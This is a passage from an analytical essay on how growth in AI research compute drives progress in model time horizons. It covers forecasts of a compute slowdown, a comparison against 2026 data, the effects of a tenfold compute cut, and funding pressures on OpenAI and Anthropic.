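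With their estimate of 0.454 for *γ* and an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI, the multiplier is about 0.89. Ten times as much research compute would then make the time horizon 7.7 times as long. The larger training run would account for a factor of 2.8, and better algorithms from additional experiments for the rest.

To check the first part, they compared models of different sizes in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family were built with nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as predicted. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and tests, or 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. However, two families are a small sample, the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and most of the time horizons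 were estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly.

One forecast uses OpenAI's projections from 2025, in which the company's compute grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The best models would then reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon would come seven years later than on the old trend.

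Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the horizon has been doubling every seven months and compute growth halves, each doubling then takes 14 months. A milestone four doublings away arrives 28 months late, and one eight doublings away, 56 months late. Accounting for the flattening increases the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

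Including the number of human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly. By the paper's rough calculation, halving compute growth would then reduce the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes the possibility that AI does so much research that progress accelerates without more compute.

### Testing the model against 2026

Kinniment and colleagues put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours in November 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a model would reach that around September 2027, two years earlier than the old trend implies and six years earlier than the slowdown forecast implies. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be systematically off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would move the date by only about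 four months.

Kinniment and colleagues' finding tests the claim that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If the two had stayed in proportion, research compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year, as time horizons now do. But OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025. Anthropic's spending grew faster during 2026, but partly because prices rose. The finding doesn't directly test what happens when compute growth slows, because that growth hasn't slowed yet.

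The acceleration also began before 2026. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at about 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the same update, links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which developers were rapidly scaling up from a small share of their compute. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share. Growth hadn't slowed by November 2026, but the prediction runs through 2027.

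AI assistance with research is another possible cause. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's study of Anthropic as evidence that extra labor, mostly from AI, roughly doubled the speed of progress before compute became a bottleneck. If so, compute was not the only limit on research. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, especially if important new methods work only at a larger scale. The evidence on labor is also disputed, because some of the speedup may have come from extra compute for experiments.

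The dates in the slowdown forecast therefore no longer hold, and the link between compute and progress is looser than in the model, but the forecast's direction is probably still right. AI systems that do research run on the same scarce chips as experiments, so a compute shortage would reduce both. Under the research-speed formula Greenblatt uses, halving the compute for experiments slows progress by a factor of about 1.4. If AI did nearly all the research and AI labor also halved, progress would slow by a factor of about 2.

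### What a tenfold cut would do

A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong considers a much larger shock, in which a developer permanently loses nine-tenths of its research compute. It estimates that progress would take about six times as long as it would if compute had stayed at its old level, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. The delay would be even longer compared with a developer whose compute kept growing.

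The analysis uses nearly the same rule for finding better algorithms as Whitfill and colleagues do, but treats training differently. It assumes that developers keep improving a model with new training, and that a better algorithm helps only with the training that comes after it. Right after the cut, progress is ten times slower, because the developer adds new training at a tenth of the old rate. It then speeds up as better algorithms make the remaining compute more productive, but it never fully recovers. If the cut makes research effort *k* times smaller, the long-run slowdown is

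*N* = (*k* × 10^*β*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

For example, if *k* is 4 and *β* is 1, then *N* is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. Progress would be four times slower if new ideas never got harder to find (*β* = 0), and nearly ten times slower if they got harder extremely quickly.

Whether compute starts growing again matters as much as the size of the cut. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its compute but then tripled what remained every year would regain its old level in about two years. The sixfold slowdown applies only if compute stays at the reduced level.

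A financial crash would be unlikely to cause a tenfold cut across the industry, because existing chips would keep working and bankrupt owners would sell or rent them to someone else. Epoch AI points out that the world's stock of AI chips could keep growing for years even if capital spending stopped growing. The figures below estimate this growth, assuming that the stock triples in 2026, as it roughly did in 2025, that computing power per dollar rises by 30% a year, and that every dollar turns into working chips within the year. They set the stock at the end of 2026 to 100 and ignore chips that wear out.

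| Spending on AI chips | Stock at end of 2027 | Stock at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows by 70% a year | 247 | 573 |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 187 | 299 |
| Halves in 2027 and stays there | 143 | 200 |
| Stops completely | 100 | 100 |

Even if spending halved, the world would have twice as much AI computing power two years later, though that is a severe slowdown compared with almost six times as much. Under the proportional model, with research keeping a constant share of the chips, time horizons would roughly double over those two years, instead of every 3.6 months at today's pace.

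### What would slow first

A gap between revenue and spending affects fundraising immediately. In October, OpenAI cut the target for its current round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI had completed $11 billion of the round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By December 2 it was still struggling to raise the rest, according to Landymore. Anthropic meanwhile raised a record $81 billion by going public. Investors are still funding frontier AI, but they have become more careful about OpenAI's losses.

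If new funding stopped altogether, Anthropic and OpenAI would be in very different positions. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what its contracts require it to spend over the following 12 months. OpenAI would eventually have to cut its costs by about half or raise its revenue to match them. Research would be the easiest large cost to cut, since the compute that serves customers brings in money. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research, so once its cash ran out, cutting research could slow its progress within months.

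Cheaper computing would partly make up for this. Chip rents would probably fall as struggling companies gave up capacity, so developers with money could run more experiments for the same price. Researchers who lost their jobs could also join those developers. One company's cuts would therefore slow the field less than they slowed the company, as long as some developers still had money.

Falling share prices need not reduce spending. The writer Benjamin Todd argued that hyperscalers could keep investing through a crash because their main businesses hold up well in bad times. He has since become less confident of this, because the hyperscalers' capital spending is now much larger relative to revenue and more of the industry's investment depends on debt. He also thinks cuts would take perhaps a couple of years to affect progress, and that further advances might have brought investors back by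 then.

Companies can cancel or delay chip orders fairly quickly, though often at a cost. New chips and data centers take time to improve models, so a sharp fall in spending in 2027 would probably slow progress increasingly during 2028 and most in 2029 and 2030.

Compute growth may slow without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors to increase spending in steps, checking what each new generation of products earns before committing more. Goldman Sachs' forecast also implies slower growth, with AI investment rising 39% relative to US GDP in 2027 but only 12% in 2028. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* forecasts 2-gigawatt training systems in 2028, where the trend since 2022 would have produced 5-gigawatt ones. It expects further construction and better chips to make up the difference by 2030, a delay of about two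 years.
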